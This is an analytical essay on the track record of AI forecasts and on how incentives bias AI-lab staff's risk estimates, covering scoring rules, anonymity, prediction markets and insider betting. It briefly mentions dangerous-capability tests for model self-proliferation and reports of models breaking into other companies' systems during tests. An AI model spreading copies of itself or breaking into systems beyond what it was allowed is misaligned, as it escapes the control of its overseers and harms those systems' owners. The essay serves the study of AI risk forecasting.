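In 2022, 169 experts and superforecasters made predictions about AI, pandemics, nuclear war and climate change in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* covers the 38 of the 172 questions that had resolved by 2025.

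On four measures of AI progress, the experts gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 24.6%, and the superforecasters 9.7%. The largest error was on the International Mathematical Olympiad, where AI reached gold-medal level in July 2025. The experts had given this a probability of 8.6% and the superforecasters 2.3%, which would give Brier scores of 0.84 and 0.95.

The experts may have done better on AI simply because they were more optimistic about technology. They also expected green technology to progress faster than the superforecasters did, and this made them less accurate. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes in 2024, while the median forecasts were 0.32 million from the superforecasters and 0.60 million from the experts. Across all the resolved questions, the two groups were about equally accurate.

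Individual forecasters failed to beat a formula that extended the current trend. Taking the median of their forecasts improved accuracy a lot, but there was no evidence that the median beat the formula either. This is partly because many questions concerned slow-moving quantities. An AI company should still calculate the trend before it asks its researchers for forecasts, so that it can see whether their private knowledge adds to it.

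People did better at forecasting 2025. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* scores the forecasts from a survey that 421 people answered around the start of that year. Most said they had professional or academic experience in AI, usually five years or less.

| Benchmark | Score when they answered | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Actual |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
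| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard maths) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |

Forecasters were furthest off on hacking. Based on the reasons they gave, Epoch AI thought that some had not extended the trend, and that others had expected companies to avoid publishing alarming scores, so they were predicting what companies would disclose rather than what their models could do.

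The survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise its official risk levels during the year. The median probabilities were 60% for hacking, 65% for model autonomy, and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI raised all three. These forecasts have an average Brier score of 0.26, slightly worse than answering 50% every time, mostly because of the weapons question. Epoch AI thinks people underestimated how much models could help non-experts. That may be right, but a company can also raise a level as a precaution, so the increases do not prove that the forecasters were wrong about the models.

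The writer Benjamin Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened, including several of his own:

| Forecast | Who made it | Predicted | Actual |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FrontierMath score, end of 2026 | Todd | 32% | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro score, end of 2026 | Todd | 23% | 53% by end of 2025 |
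| OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined annualised revenue, end of 2026 | Superforecasters | $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solves a major open maths problem | Over 1,000 AI researchers (median) | About 2054 | September 2026 |

Todd concluded that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, and that AI experts underestimated it less. He chose which forecasts to examine, so the sample is not neutral, but a 28-year error is hard to explain by selection. Most forecasters were right that AI would not have large effects on GDP or employment by now.

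Experts' forecasts of AI progress were still too slow in spring 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that the median expert predicted the best model would reach 3.4 hours on METR's 80% time horizon by the end of the year. A model at that level succeeds 80% of the time on software tasks that take a human expert 3.4 hours. METR measured 3.1 hours on 8 May, three days before the survey closed.

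Superforecasters have been better at predicting when AI would overtake them at forecasting. In a survey discussed in Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*, their median date for AI beating the ForecastBench forecasting benchmark was 2028, compared with 2030 for experts and 2033 for the public. AI had already matched superforecasters on the benchmark by July 2026, so 2028 looks much more likely than 2033.

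### A virology test and a laboratory trial

In *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters when AI would match the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test. This is a written test about troubleshooting laboratory experiments. Most expected it to happen after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model had done it by April 2025, within months of the survey. In *AIs are expert level at many virology skills*, o3 scored 43.8%, while virologists averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialities.

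The median expert had also said that this result would raise the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic with over 100,000 deaths from 0.3% to 1.5%. By the experts' own reasoning, the risk was already about five times their baseline. But after o3 had passed the test, the institute asked a different group about a similar outbreak in 2028, and the median was again 0.3%. The second group may never have found the test alarming, or people may take a test less seriously once a model has passed it. A company that plans around a conditional forecast should ask its experts again when the condition is met.

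The second group, whose main task was to predict the results of a laboratory trial, made the opposite mistake. Active Site, a nonprofit that evaluates AI in biology, gave 153 novices eight weeks to grow human cells, assemble pieces of DNA and produce a virus. Half could use only the internet, and the others could also use AI models from summer 2025. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, compares the results with forecasts from 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists.

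| Share completing all three tasks | Internet only | Internet and AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Superforecasters' median forecast | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists' median forecast | 30% | 40% |
| Everyone's median forecast | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The percentages amount to about five successes without AI and four with it, which are too few to rule out a modest benefit. The trial is still good evidence against the median forecast of a 27% success rate, which would have meant about 21 successes in the AI group.

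The virologists were the least accurate, mostly because they overrated novices in general. The gap between their two medians was ten points, only slightly larger than the superforecasters' eight. People who have done laboratory work for years may forget how hard it is to learn. With only 17 virologists, the differences between the groups could also be due to chance.

In the same year, AI beat forecasts on a written virology test but fell short of forecasts for laboratory work. An AI lab researcher who has seen a model do very well on the written test could easily overestimate what a student could do in a laboratory with its help.

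### Developers who misjudged their own speed

Programmers have also misjudged AI's effect on their own work. In early 2025, METR ran a trial in which 16 experienced open-source developers worked on 246 tasks from software projects they knew well. METR decided at random whether they could use AI on each task. The developers expected AI to cut the time they needed by 24%, and afterwards they thought it had cut it by 20%. It had increased the time by 19% (95% confidence interval 2% to 39%), so tasks with AI took over one and a half times as long as the developers had expected (1.19/0.76).

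The outsiders METR asked to predict the result did even worse. Economists expected AI to cut the time by 39%, and machine-learning experts expected 38%. The developers' experience may have made them a little more cautious, but they still did not realize they were getting slower.

METR started a larger trial that August with newer tools. Developers from the first trial now took 18% less time with AI, and new recruits took 4% less, although both confidence intervals included a slowdown. But METR (2026) called these results unreliable, because more developers were refusing to take part if they had to work without AI. The developers who benefit most from AI are probably the least willing to work without it, so the true speedup was likely larger.

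The slowdown the trial found in early 2025 is therefore a poor guide to how AI affects programmers today. The trial is still good evidence that people can misjudge their own productivity even just after doing the work, which is a problem for any survey that relies on such estimates, including Anthropic's.

In a survey published in May, METR (2026) found that participants thought AI had tripled their speed and made their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. Looking back to March 2025, when the first trial was under way, they thought AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable. This doesn't strictly conflict with the trial's result, because the estimate came from different people and was about value instead of speed.

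METR's staff gave the lowest estimates of any subgroup. METR suspects they had in mind the gap between perceived and actual productivity in its earlier trial. If so, showing a company's researchers the trial results before they estimate their own uplift might lower their answers, though lower answers would not necessarily be more accurate.

### Company leaders' predictions

In March 2025, Dario Amodei said at the Council on Foreign Relations that AI would be writing "90 percent of the code" within three to six months and might be writing "essentially all of the code" within 12 months. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), a website that scores prominent predictions, counts the 90% forecast as a miss.

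Amodei's forecast that AI would write 90% of code within six months was wrong for the world's code, but he did not specify whose code he meant, so it fails the clarity test. In August 2026, 11 months after the six months ended, Anthropic was saying that Claude wrote a "large majority" of the code in its products, which could be more or less than 90%. Even on a generous reading, the forecast was late.

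The site also scores as misses two predictions about 2025 that other company leaders made without giving probabilities. *Introducing LEAP* quotes Elon Musk writing in December 2024 that it was "increasingly likely" AI would surpass any single human's intelligence by the end of 2025. Sam Altman wrote in January 2025 that "we may see the first AI agents 'join the workforce'" that year.

Only one of the five predictions the site had settled by September 2026 was right. The site collects the "loudest" predictions, which are probably bolder than what the same people would say in a careful interview. It also gives the same verdict to a forecast that comes true a few months late and one that is decades off.

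Todd found the company leaders only slightly too optimistic, and suggests that when they said something would happen in six months, it usually took six to 18. By that rule, Amodei's prediction that AI would write 90% of code should have come true by September 2026 at the latest, which is plausible for Anthropic's own code. *AI 2027*, a scenario whose lead author used to work at OpenAI, has also held up well. Todd cites an estimate that events have moved 70% to 90% as fast as in the scenario. It underestimated the largest AI company's annualised revenue in September 2026, giving $38 billion when Anthropic's was around $65 billion.

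In October 2025, Altman announced that OpenAI had set an internal goal of having "an automated AI research intern by September of 2026", and said the company might "totally fail" at it. This was a target, so it does not show how likely OpenAI's researchers thought they were to succeed. Altman's post also did not define "intern". A model that finishes week-long engineering projects but designs useless experiments might qualify at one company and not at another. If OpenAI had asked its researchers for the probability that a model would pass a specific test by that date, it could now score their forecasts.

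### Staff at the leading companies

When the Forecasting Research Institute launched its expert panel in 2025, 20 of the panel's 76 industry members worked at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia. The institute compared the forecasts of computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy experts, and found statistically significant differences in 32 of 408 comparisons. Chance alone would produce about 20, so it concluded that the groups largely expected the same future.

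This is some evidence against the common belief that AI company employees expect much faster progress than other experts do. But the institute grouped the 20 employees with 56 other people from industry, which could hide a difference. Even if all 20 had given higher forecasts than everyone else, the industry median would have risen only to about the 68th percentile of the other 56 people's forecasts.

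Insiders could have an advantage even if their forecasts on public questions were similar to those of outsiders. The panel's questions include topics such as drug sales and electricity use, where access to an unreleased model helps little. The institute planned to compare the accuracy of its expert subgroups as questions resolved. Scores for the 20 insiders would be more useful if they covered questions about the next few months of AI progress, on which insiders ought to do best.

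### Google DeepMind's hired forecasters

For *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities* (2024), Google DeepMind hired professional forecasters to predict when models would do well on its tests of persuasion, hacking, self-reasoning and self-proliferation. Self-proliferation is a model's ability to obtain money and computing power and spread copies of itself. The forecasters' dates ranged from 2025 to 2029, depending on the capability.

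For hacking, the early part of that range looks right. Many of DeepMind's tests were competition exercises like those in Cybench, where the best score reached 82% by the end of 2025, and in August 2026 OpenAI's Astra was breaking into hardened systems. But the forecasters don't deserve much credit, because the range is so wide, and high scores on other tests don't show that a model would pass DeepMind's. DeepMind could settle the question by running its 2024 tests on each new model and publishing the date when one first passes.

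### Would a correction help?

Forecasters have often underestimated AI, but adjusting every new forecast upwards could cause large errors, because a correction that works on one question can fail badly on another. On Cybench, the median forecast was 62% and the actual score was 82%. In odds, these are 1.6 to 1 and 4.6 to 1, so a correction fitted to this miss would multiply the odds by 2.8.

This adjustment would have raised the SWE-bench Verified forecast from 88% to 95%, when the actual score was 81%. It would also have raised the laboratory trial's forecast of success with AI from 27% to 51%, when the actual figure was 5%.

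Adjusting forecasts to correct for several of the misses would not be much safer, because the misses share a cause. AI progress sped up in 2024, and Todd writes that in early 2025 he did not know whether the faster trend would last, so he often predicted something between the old and new trends. Many forecasters who underestimated test scores probably did the same. If so, their dozens of misses are closer to one large mistake than to dozens of independent ones, and a slowdown could just as quickly turn underestimates into overestimates.

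Older forecasts did not consistently underestimate the pace of AI progress. In a 2016 survey, 352 AI researchers predicted when AI would reach 32 milestones, such as folding laundry and writing school essays. After the release of ChatGPT, Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* judged these predictions "just right" overall.

Forecasters also learn from their mistakes. Todd realised that he had misread benchmark trends. When progress is exponential, a rise from 2% to 4% is as large a step as one from 10% to 20%, but he had treated it more like one from 10% to 12%. He says his forecasts improved after he corrected this at the end of 2025. Organisers who then adjusted his answers upwards would be correcting the same error twice. Applying the correction meant for outsiders to company leaders would also make the leaders' forecasts worse, because their dates have tended to be too early.

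Widening people's ranges is less risky than shifting them, because it does not require knowing the direction of the next error. Nicholas Carlini, a computer scientist, asked his readers for 90% ranges on questions about AI in 2027, such as how the best system would rank in a programming contest. Many of the ranges were so narrow and so far apart that no answer could fall within more than half of them. Organisers can detect this kind of overconfidence before anyone knows the outcome.

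An AI company that wants to correct its researchers' forecasts should keep separate records of their forecasts about test scores, trials with people, and the company's decisions, since errors on one have been a poor guide to errors on the others. It should test any correction on new forecasts of the same kind before relying on it, and publish the uncorrected forecasts too. Until a correction has been tested, the company could show each researcher the current trend and their own past errors, and let them decide whether to change their forecast.

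## Incentives that bias insiders, and ways to counter them

Seed questions won't detect a well-calibrated researcher who reports a probability they don't believe. A researcher may do this because the answer could affect the value of their shares, the launch date of their product or how seriously managers take a risk that worries them.

### Pressures that lower estimates of danger

Many AI company employees own shares or options, which may push their estimates of some dangerous capabilities down and others up. If a company announced that its model could help someone make a biological weapon, it might have to delay the release and pay for stricter safeguards, which would probably lower the share price. News that a model is automating research could raise the share price. For example, investors could have taken Anthropic's warning that it "may imminently meet" its research threshold as a sign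 of strong products.

No published study seems to have measured this bias in AI lab staff. The closest evidence comes from *Corporate Prediction Markets* (Cowgill and Zitzewitz, 2013), which examines internal betting markets at Google, Ford and Koch Industries. Employees traded contracts that paid out if an event happened, such as a product launching on time, so a contract's price served as the group's estimate of the event's probability. When Google's shares had risen by 2% the day before, prices for outcomes that were good for the company were 3 to 4 percentage points higher than usual. The effect faded almost at once, which suggests that it came from employees' mood and not from an attempt to protect the share price.

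Google's staff were most optimistic about project deadlines. When the market gave a project an even chance of finishing on time, the study's regression implies that the real chance was about 25%. Staff showed no clear optimism about product quality or demand, and prices on outside news were too pessimistic. People who worked on a project, and their friends, were more likely than others to bet on its success. They may have wanted to impress managers, or may have sincerely overrated their own team.

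Ford's employees overrated how much focus groups would like new car features. But the only way to bet on a feature was to buy a contract, so Cowgill and Zitzewitz could not separate optimism from a preference for buying. They found almost no optimism in Koch's markets, which covered events outside the company, such as commodity prices and unemployment. Organisers should therefore expect the most bias when they ask researchers about their own team's model.

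### Engineers and managers at NASA

After the Space Shuttle Challenger broke apart in 1986, killing its crew of seven, the physicist Richard Feynman served on the commission that investigated. His appendix to its report, *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, compares estimates of the chance of losing a Shuttle on any one flight. Working engineers put it near 1 in 100 and managers near 1 in 100,000. At the managers' rate, NASA could have launched a Shuttle every day for almost 300 years and expected to lose only one.

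Past launches supported the engineers. A safety officer counted 121 failures in nearly 2,900 rocket flights, or about 1 in 24. Feynman thought 1 in 50 was a fairer estimate for mature rockets and that great care might bring the rate below 1 in 100. NASA officials argued that because the Shuttle carried people, its chance of success was "necessarily very close to 1.0". Feynman could not tell whether they meant that it was close to 1 or that it ought to be.

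He interviewed engineers after the accident, so hindsight may have raised their estimates. Later flights are a fairer test. The Shuttle flew 110 more missions, with redesigned boosters, and NASA lost one, Columbia in 2003. The chance of losing at least one would have been about 1 in 900 using the managers' figure and 67% using the engineers'.

Feynman also collected estimates of the chance that the Shuttle's main engines would cause a mission to fail:

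| Source of the estimate | Chance of failure |
| --- | --- |
| NASA management | 1 in 100,000 |
| Engineers at Rocketdyne, which made the engines | 1 in 10,000 |
| Engineers at NASA's Marshall centre | 1 in 300 |
| An independent engineer consulting for NASA | 1 or 2 in 100 |

Rocketdyne's engineers gave a figure 33 times lower than Marshall's. Their employer sold the engines, which may explain the difference, but they also knew the engines best. The consultant had less at stake than either group but was probably too pessimistic, so an independent estimate isn't automatically better. The main engines never destroyed a Shuttle in 135 flights. If the consultant's figures were right, the chance of that record was only 7% to 26%, although NASA also improved the engines over time.

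The managers may have believed their own estimates. Feynman thought they exaggerated the Shuttle's reliability "to the point of fantasy", but he did not know whether the exaggeration was meant for outsiders or for themselves. Flight reviewers had taken the success of earlier launches with damaged booster seals as evidence that the damage was safe. An AI researcher might reason the same way about earlier models that their company released without a disaster.

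Burdensome safeguards can also lead people to distort the standard they are judging against. Under NASA's original rule, an engine part could run for only half as long as two test samples had run without failing. Inspectors then found cracked turbine blades after the equivalent of 1,375 seconds at full power. NASA set the limit at 1,375 seconds instead of half that, when Challenger was due to fly with an engine close to the limit. People at NASA also argued that only a broken blade counted as a failure, not a cracked one.

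As its models approach a capability threshold, an AI company could reinterpret the threshold to make it harder to reach. Anthropic's July 2026 rewording did the opposite, making its research threshold easier to reach. There is no good evidence yet on whether AI researchers lower their own probabilities when a high answer would trigger expensive safeguards.

### Pressures that raise estimates of capability

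An AI company that expects its next model to be extraordinary will hire people and raise money more easily. This incentive could explain why company leaders' public predictions have tended to come true late, but so could ordinary enthusiasm. A researcher answering privately has less to gain from a bold prediction than a chief executive speaking to investors.

Researchers who worry about safety may exaggerate a risk because they expect managers to ignore a low number. Someone who believes the risk is 5% may say 20% for this reason, while someone else with the same belief may say 1% to avoid looking alarmist. Nobody seems to have measured how often either happens. The Forecasting Research Institute found that industry staff mostly forecast like other experts, but this is only weak evidence against a large bias because the study covered few people at the leading companies.

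A researcher may overstate a capability when it sounds like a selling point and understate it when it sounds like a danger. To check for this, organisers could ask about the same ability in two surveys some weeks apart. In a survey about security products, they might ask whether the next model will be able to find and fix serious flaws in a hardened browser without help. In a later survey about the cyber threshold, they might ask whether it will be able to find and exploit such flaws. Exploiting a flaw is a different task from fixing it, so the answers may differ, but a researcher who says 70% and then 10% should be able to explain why.

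Who joins a lab and who stays can bias estimates in either direction. People who expect AI to become very powerful are probably more eager to work on it, while people who think it too dangerous may refuse or leave. *AI 2027*'s lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, left OpenAI in 2024 after losing confidence that it would behave responsibly. Suppose 12 members of a panel put a risk at 10% and four put it at 50%, so the average is 20%. If three of the four worried members resign, the average falls to 13%, although nobody has changed their mind. The organisers could keep recent leavers on the panel for a few months, until their knowledge is out of date.

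*Using Prediction Markets to Track Information Flows* (Cowgill, Wolfers and Zitzewitz, 2008) found that Google's new employees were more optimistic than its established ones. This may be because optimists choose to join. But most of the new employees had come straight from university and may not have realised that Google's official goals were ambitious targets, which it expected to meet only 65% of the time.

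### How an outside stake defeats a scoring rule

A proper scoring rule rewards honesty only if people care about nothing except their score. Suppose the organisers charge a researcher *k* dollars times the squared error of a forecast. The researcher also gains *b* dollars per unit by which they lower the reported probability, where one unit is the whole distance from 100% to 0%. If they believe *p* and report *r*, their expected loss is

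*k*(*r* − *p*)² + *kp*(1 − *p*) + *br*.

This is smallest when 2*k*(*r* − *p*) + *b* = 0, so the best report is

*r* = *p* − *b*/(2*k*).

With *k* = 1,000 and *b* = 400, researchers do best to report 20 percentage points less than they believe, so someone who believes 30% reports 10%. The false report costs them $40 in extra expected penalties but earns them $80. Anyone who believes 20% or less does best to report zero, so the organisers cannot tell a researcher who believes 20% from one who believes 1%. For a researcher who gains from a higher estimate, *b* is negative and the report is too high.

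Adding 20 points back to every answer would not help, because the organisers don't know anyone's *b* and researchers who expected the correction could lower their answers further. To keep the distortion to one point, *k* has to be 50 times *b*, or $20,000 in this example.

Real stakes may be much larger. Suppose a researcher owns $2 million in shares and thinks they would gain 0.1% if the company's published estimate were 20 points lower. That gain is worth $2,000, so *b* is 10,000. If the published estimate is the average of 16 people's answers, each answer has only a sixteenth of the effect, and *b* falls to 625. With *k* at 1,000, the researcher still does best by reporting 31 points below their true belief, or zero if they believe 31% or less. If all 16 own similar shares, the average is biased by about as much.

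A fixed cut-off gives people whose estimates are near it a strong incentive to move their answers to the side they prefer. Under the same scoring rule, a researcher who believes the probability is 60% would lose an expected $12.10 by reporting 49%, which would fit in Anthropic's "under 50%" box. Avoiding a month's delay to a project is worth far more than that to most people.

The distortion also grows when organisers can score only some of the answers. Lehmann (2024), in *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*, notes that a proper scoring rule still encourages honesty even if someone only might check the answer. This is true only if the researcher has no outside stake. If the organisers expect to check one answer in ten, the effective *k* in the example falls from 1,000 to 100, and the researcher does best by reporting zero, whatever they believe.

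Rewards for forecasting a disaster fail if nobody can collect them afterwards. Lehmann gives the example of paying employees at the end of a quarter for forecasting whether their firm will go bankrupt. They all have an incentive to say there is no chance of bankruptcy, since they will be paid only if the firm survives. Asking about test results and uplift trials avoids this problem, because the company will still be able to pay.

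Reducing *b* is usually cheaper than raising *k*. For example, a company could stop tying panel members' bonuses to a launch date.

### Anonymity towards the employer

Researchers have less reason to please their managers if the managers can't see who said what. An outside organisation can collect the answers, keep the names to itself and give the company only the combined result with paraphrased reasons. IDEA's codenames hide participants from each other, but not from a facilitator who works for the company. Anonymity doesn't remove the incentive for researchers who own shares to give low estimates, because a low estimate helps the share price even if nobody knows who gave it.

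No published trial seems to have tested whether AI lab staff give different probabilities when managers can see their names. A company could run one by telling a random half of its panel that managers will see their names, and the other half that only an outsider will. But a panel of 16 would be too small. If answers have a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, the two halves' averages would have to differ by about 20 points to stand out from chance. Several companies would need to run the same trial and combine their results.

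In a small team, averages can reveal one person's answer. If eight people average 20% and the average rises to 25% when a ninth joins, anyone can work out that the ninth said 65%, provided the others kept their answers. In a team of two, each person can deduce the other's answer from the average. If a survey offers only a few options and everyone picks the same one, the result reveals everyone's answer, however large the group.

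The organisers should therefore keep the panel's membership fixed between reports and avoid publishing averages for single teams. They may also have to withhold the individual answers that Hemming and colleagues recommend publishing, or release them only to an outside reviewer. Written reasons need the most care, since a forecaster may describe an experiment that only one or two people have seen.

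### Outside interviewers

An outside interviewer can ask follow-up questions, which isn't possible with a form, and doesn't decide anyone's promotion. For example, when Feynman talked with NASA's engineers, the estimate he reported from those at Marshall put the chance of failure over 300 times as high as their managers' estimate did. It is unclear how much his independence mattered, since nobody compared what the engineers told him with what they would have told NASA.

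Some AI policy researchers don't trust companies to report on themselves. *We can't trust them completely* (Gioino, 2026) quotes Alan Chan of the think tank GovAI, who told reporters that models running inside AI companies had not necessarily gone through much safety testing. He also thought that the evaluations companies publish might not represent how they had used their models. OpenAI and Anthropic have acknowledged running models without their usual safeguards during tests in which the models broke into other companies' systems. Chan was talking about companies, so his remarks don't show that individual researchers misreport their beliefs, but they give interviewers a good reason to ask how staff use a model internally as well as how it scored.

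METR's interviews at Anthropic show that companies will sometimes let outsiders interview their researchers. The researchers disagreed about how much AI was speeding up their work, so they evidently weren't all repeating an official answer. But METR did not compare its interviews with an internal survey using the same questions, so there is no measure of how much more candid people were with METR.

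In a small team, managers know who was interviewed, so if the final report mentions a worried engineer, they may guess who it was. Interviewers can make guessing harder by speaking to everyone on the team, which also avoids the bias of Anthropic's selective follow-up on Opus 4.6. Interviewers should choose the interviewees themselves.

### Peer prediction and the Bayesian truth serum

Organisers can't score a judgement such as "this model already meets the threshold" against the truth if nobody will ever establish it. They can instead use peer-prediction methods, which score each person's answer against other people's. When the truth will become known, Lehmann recommends scoring answers against it directly.

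The simplest method pays people for giving matching answers, but it discourages them from revealing what only they know. Lehmann's example is a game in which players label a photograph of an Iberian lynx. A player who recognises the species does better by writing just "lynx", because the other player probably won't be so specific. An AI researcher who has seen an unusual result would have the same reason to keep quiet about it.

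The Bayesian truth serum, which the economist Drazen Prelec proposed in 2004, rewards answers that are more common than the group predicted. Each person answers the question and also predicts what share of the group will give each answer. Suppose 20 researchers say whether a model has crossed a threshold, and six of them (30%) say yes. If the group's average prediction was 15%, everyone who said yes scores ln(0.30/0.15) = 0.69, and everyone who said no scores ln(0.70/0.85) = −0.19. A second part of the score rewards accurate predictions of the others' answers.

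The method relies on people treating their own opinion as evidence of what others think. A researcher who privately believes the answer is yes will tend to expect more yes answers than colleagues do. The researcher therefore expects yes to be surprisingly common, so an honest answer has the highest expected score.

*Creating Truth-Telling Incentives with the Bayesian Truth Serum* reports tests in which people said which brand names and scientific terms they recognised. A third of the items were invented. People paid according to their truth serum scores claimed to recognise fewer of the invented items, even when they had another incentive to exaggerate. This is encouraging, but saying whether you recognise a brand is much easier than judging a new model.

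Other experiments have been less successful. *Putting Peer Prediction Under the Micro(economic)scope and Making Truth-telling Focal* (2016) describes one on Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks. Participants were truthful more often when they got a fixed payment than when their pay depended on peer prediction. One possible reason is that, under peer prediction, participants can also score well by all giving the same answer regardless of what they have seen.

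A variant called reciprocal scoring rewards a group for matching the median forecast of another group. Lehmann describes a trial by Ezra Karger and colleagues in which 1,284 people recruited online made ten forecasts. Those told to predict the forecasts of a team of superforecasters were significantly more accurate than those who had no incentive. The participants had no stake in the answers, though, and those predicting the superforecasters may have assumed the superforecasters were close to the truth.

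AI lab researchers have a stake in the answer, and peer scoring can make their bias worse. A researcher who believes 30%, but expects colleagues to report 10% to protect a launch, gets the best score by reporting 10%. Scoring the researcher against superforecasters instead would remove the colleagues' influence, but superforecasters haven't seen the unreleased model. The researcher would have to guess what people without inside information think, which defeats the purpose of asking an insider.

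The Bayesian truth serum is also harder to use with small groups. Its original proof requires many respondents, and in a team of five, one person's answer changes the share choosing an option by 20 percentage points. Members of a small team can easily agree on their answers beforehand.

After reviewing more than 25 of these methods, Lehmann concluded that there was not yet enough evidence to recommend using them in science, policy or business. Most are too complicated for respondents to understand, and incentives don't work on people who don't understand them. He also notes that people who care about the resulting decision need different methods. AI lab staff do care, so a company would do better to focus on questions whose answers it can check.

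### Internal prediction markets

An internal prediction market gives people a reason to trade against biased colleagues. If a launch team pushes the price of "the model will cross the threshold" down to 10%, someone who thinks the probability is 30% can buy contracts and expect a profit. This trading can make the market price more accurate than many of the traders' own estimates.

Company prediction markets have forecast well. Ford's market had a squared error about 25% lower than that of the company's expert sales forecasters, although a gap that large would arise by chance about one time in ten. Google's had an error 27% lower than that of forecasts based on ranges its product managers had set, and Koch's had errors 8% to 9% lower than those of similar benchmarks. The optimism in Google's market also disappeared over two and a half years, as unsuccessful traders dropped out and others learned.

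Google spent $10,000 a quarter on prizes, or about $25 to $100 per active trader, and Koch offered only recognition. Small prizes are enough to make people think, but by the shading formula they would do little to offset the incentive from a researcher's shares.

At Google, other traders partly offset the bias of people close to a project. Team members and their friends made only 10% of the trades, and experienced engineers at headquarters who didn't work on the project were less optimistic and made more money. A team of eight who all work on the same model may have no such group to trade against the bias. Cowgill and colleagues also found that people who sat within a few feet of each other traded alike, so eight neighbours may provide much less information than eight people from across the company.

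Small markets can still work. The market in Koch had only 57 traders, who averaged 220 trades each, and its forecasts were well calibrated from the start. Traders could always trade with the software, at a price that rose when people bought and fell when they sold, so nobody had to wait for a partner. But the traders were chosen for relevant expertise and were asked about the outside world, not their own work.

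Manipulating this kind of market can be cheap. Suppose the organisers start the price at 50% and accept a maximum loss of $1,000. A trader who thinks the current price of 30% is right but pushes it down to 10% expects to lose about $220. A large shareholder might gladly pay that. Colleagues can profit by pushing the price back, if they notice and are willing to bet against a coworker. Cowgill and Zitzewitz cite one laboratory experiment in which manipulators did not reduce accuracy, and another in which their effect depended on what information the traders had.

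Managers may also dislike the forecasts. Cowgill and Zitzewitz know of four companies where senior managers shut down or limited a market after it predicted problems with a project. At Google, by contrast, a senior executive acknowledged that staff had bet heavily against a hiring goal the company had missed for six quarters, and announced changes to the plan. Google met the goal that quarter. Asterisk's *The Death and Life of Prediction Markets at Google* describes the record of company markets as mixed.

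A market on dangerous capabilities would be especially awkward for a publicly traded company, because a sudden rise in the probability that a model will cross a threshold could give employees inside information. For the same reason, Google did not run markets on the goals that mattered most to its share price, such as advertising revenue. An AI company could restrict the market to a few people who are already barred from trading its shares, but that would leave fewer people to correct each other.

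### Bets on public markets

Some insiders appear to have bet on AI companies' plans on public sites such as Polymarket and Kalshi. Drew reports in *Polymarket Bets on OpenAI, Google Raise Insider Trading Suspicions* that several accounts bet that OpenAI would release a new language model by 13 December 2025. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on 11 December, and four of the accounts made over $13,000 between them. That looks suspicious, but it doesn't prove that the bettors worked at OpenAI.

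In another case, Slashdot's *OpenAI Fires an Employee For Prediction Market Insider Trading*, quoting Wired, reports that OpenAI confirmed it had dismissed an employee for using its confidential information on prediction markets, but did not say what the employee had bet on. Gizmodo's *The Great Insider Trading Reckoning Reportedly Hits OpenAI* mentions 77 suspicious positions across 60 accounts, including bets on when OpenAI would release GPT-5 and its video model Sora.

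In the largest case, *Google Employee Charged With Insider Trading* (U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York, May 2026) alleged that a Google engineer had risked about $2.75 million on Google-related bets and made about $1.2 million using confidential data. *Google information security engineer charged with using inside information to make $1M* (ABC News, 2026) reported that he bet a particular singer would be Google's most-searched person of 2025 when Polymarket gave this almost no chance. Google said he had used a tool available to all its employees, so if the allegations are true, any of them could have shown that the market's odds were badly wrong.

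The law on such bets is still unsettled. In September the engineer asked the court to dismiss the charges, according to Slashdot's *Google Engineer Accused of Polymarket Insider Trading Says He Was Just Gambling* (2026). In October a Manhattan judge was considering whether a former special forces soldier had committed insider trading by betting on the removal of Venezuela's president, which the soldier had helped plan (Fisher, *Manhattan judge considers whether ex-special forces soldier's prediction market bet*, 2026).

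Prediction sites have argued that insiders' bets are useful because they make prices more accurate. This is true when an insider knows the answer but can't affect it. Some insiders may be able to affect it, for example by delaying a release or by giving a low estimate to the panel that decides whether a model has crossed a threshold. A researcher who stands to win $5,000 if the company doesn't declare a threshold crossed by June has a reason to give a low estimate, even if a scoring rule rewards honest ones.

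Ordinary share-trading rules don't solve this. Intelligize's *Easy Prediction for 2026* points out that Anthropic's plan for managing employees' share sales would not cover a bet on when a model will be released. Organisers should require panel members to declare any bets related to the questions and to make no new ones. In a small company, this requirement relies mostly on trust, because people can bet under false names.

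### Legal protection for staff who speak

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, bars developers of the most capable AI models from punishing employees for reporting a catastrophic danger or a violation of the act. This protection covers only staff whose job includes assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. They can report to the state's attorney general, federal authorities, their managers, or colleagues with the power to investigate. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel.

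The law was not written for probability surveys and leaves gaps. It may not cover an engineer who trains models but has no responsibility for safety. Its list of recipients does not include an outside interviewer. It also requires reasonable cause to believe there is a "specific and substantial danger", and it is unclear whether a researcher who sees a 5% chance of one would qualify.

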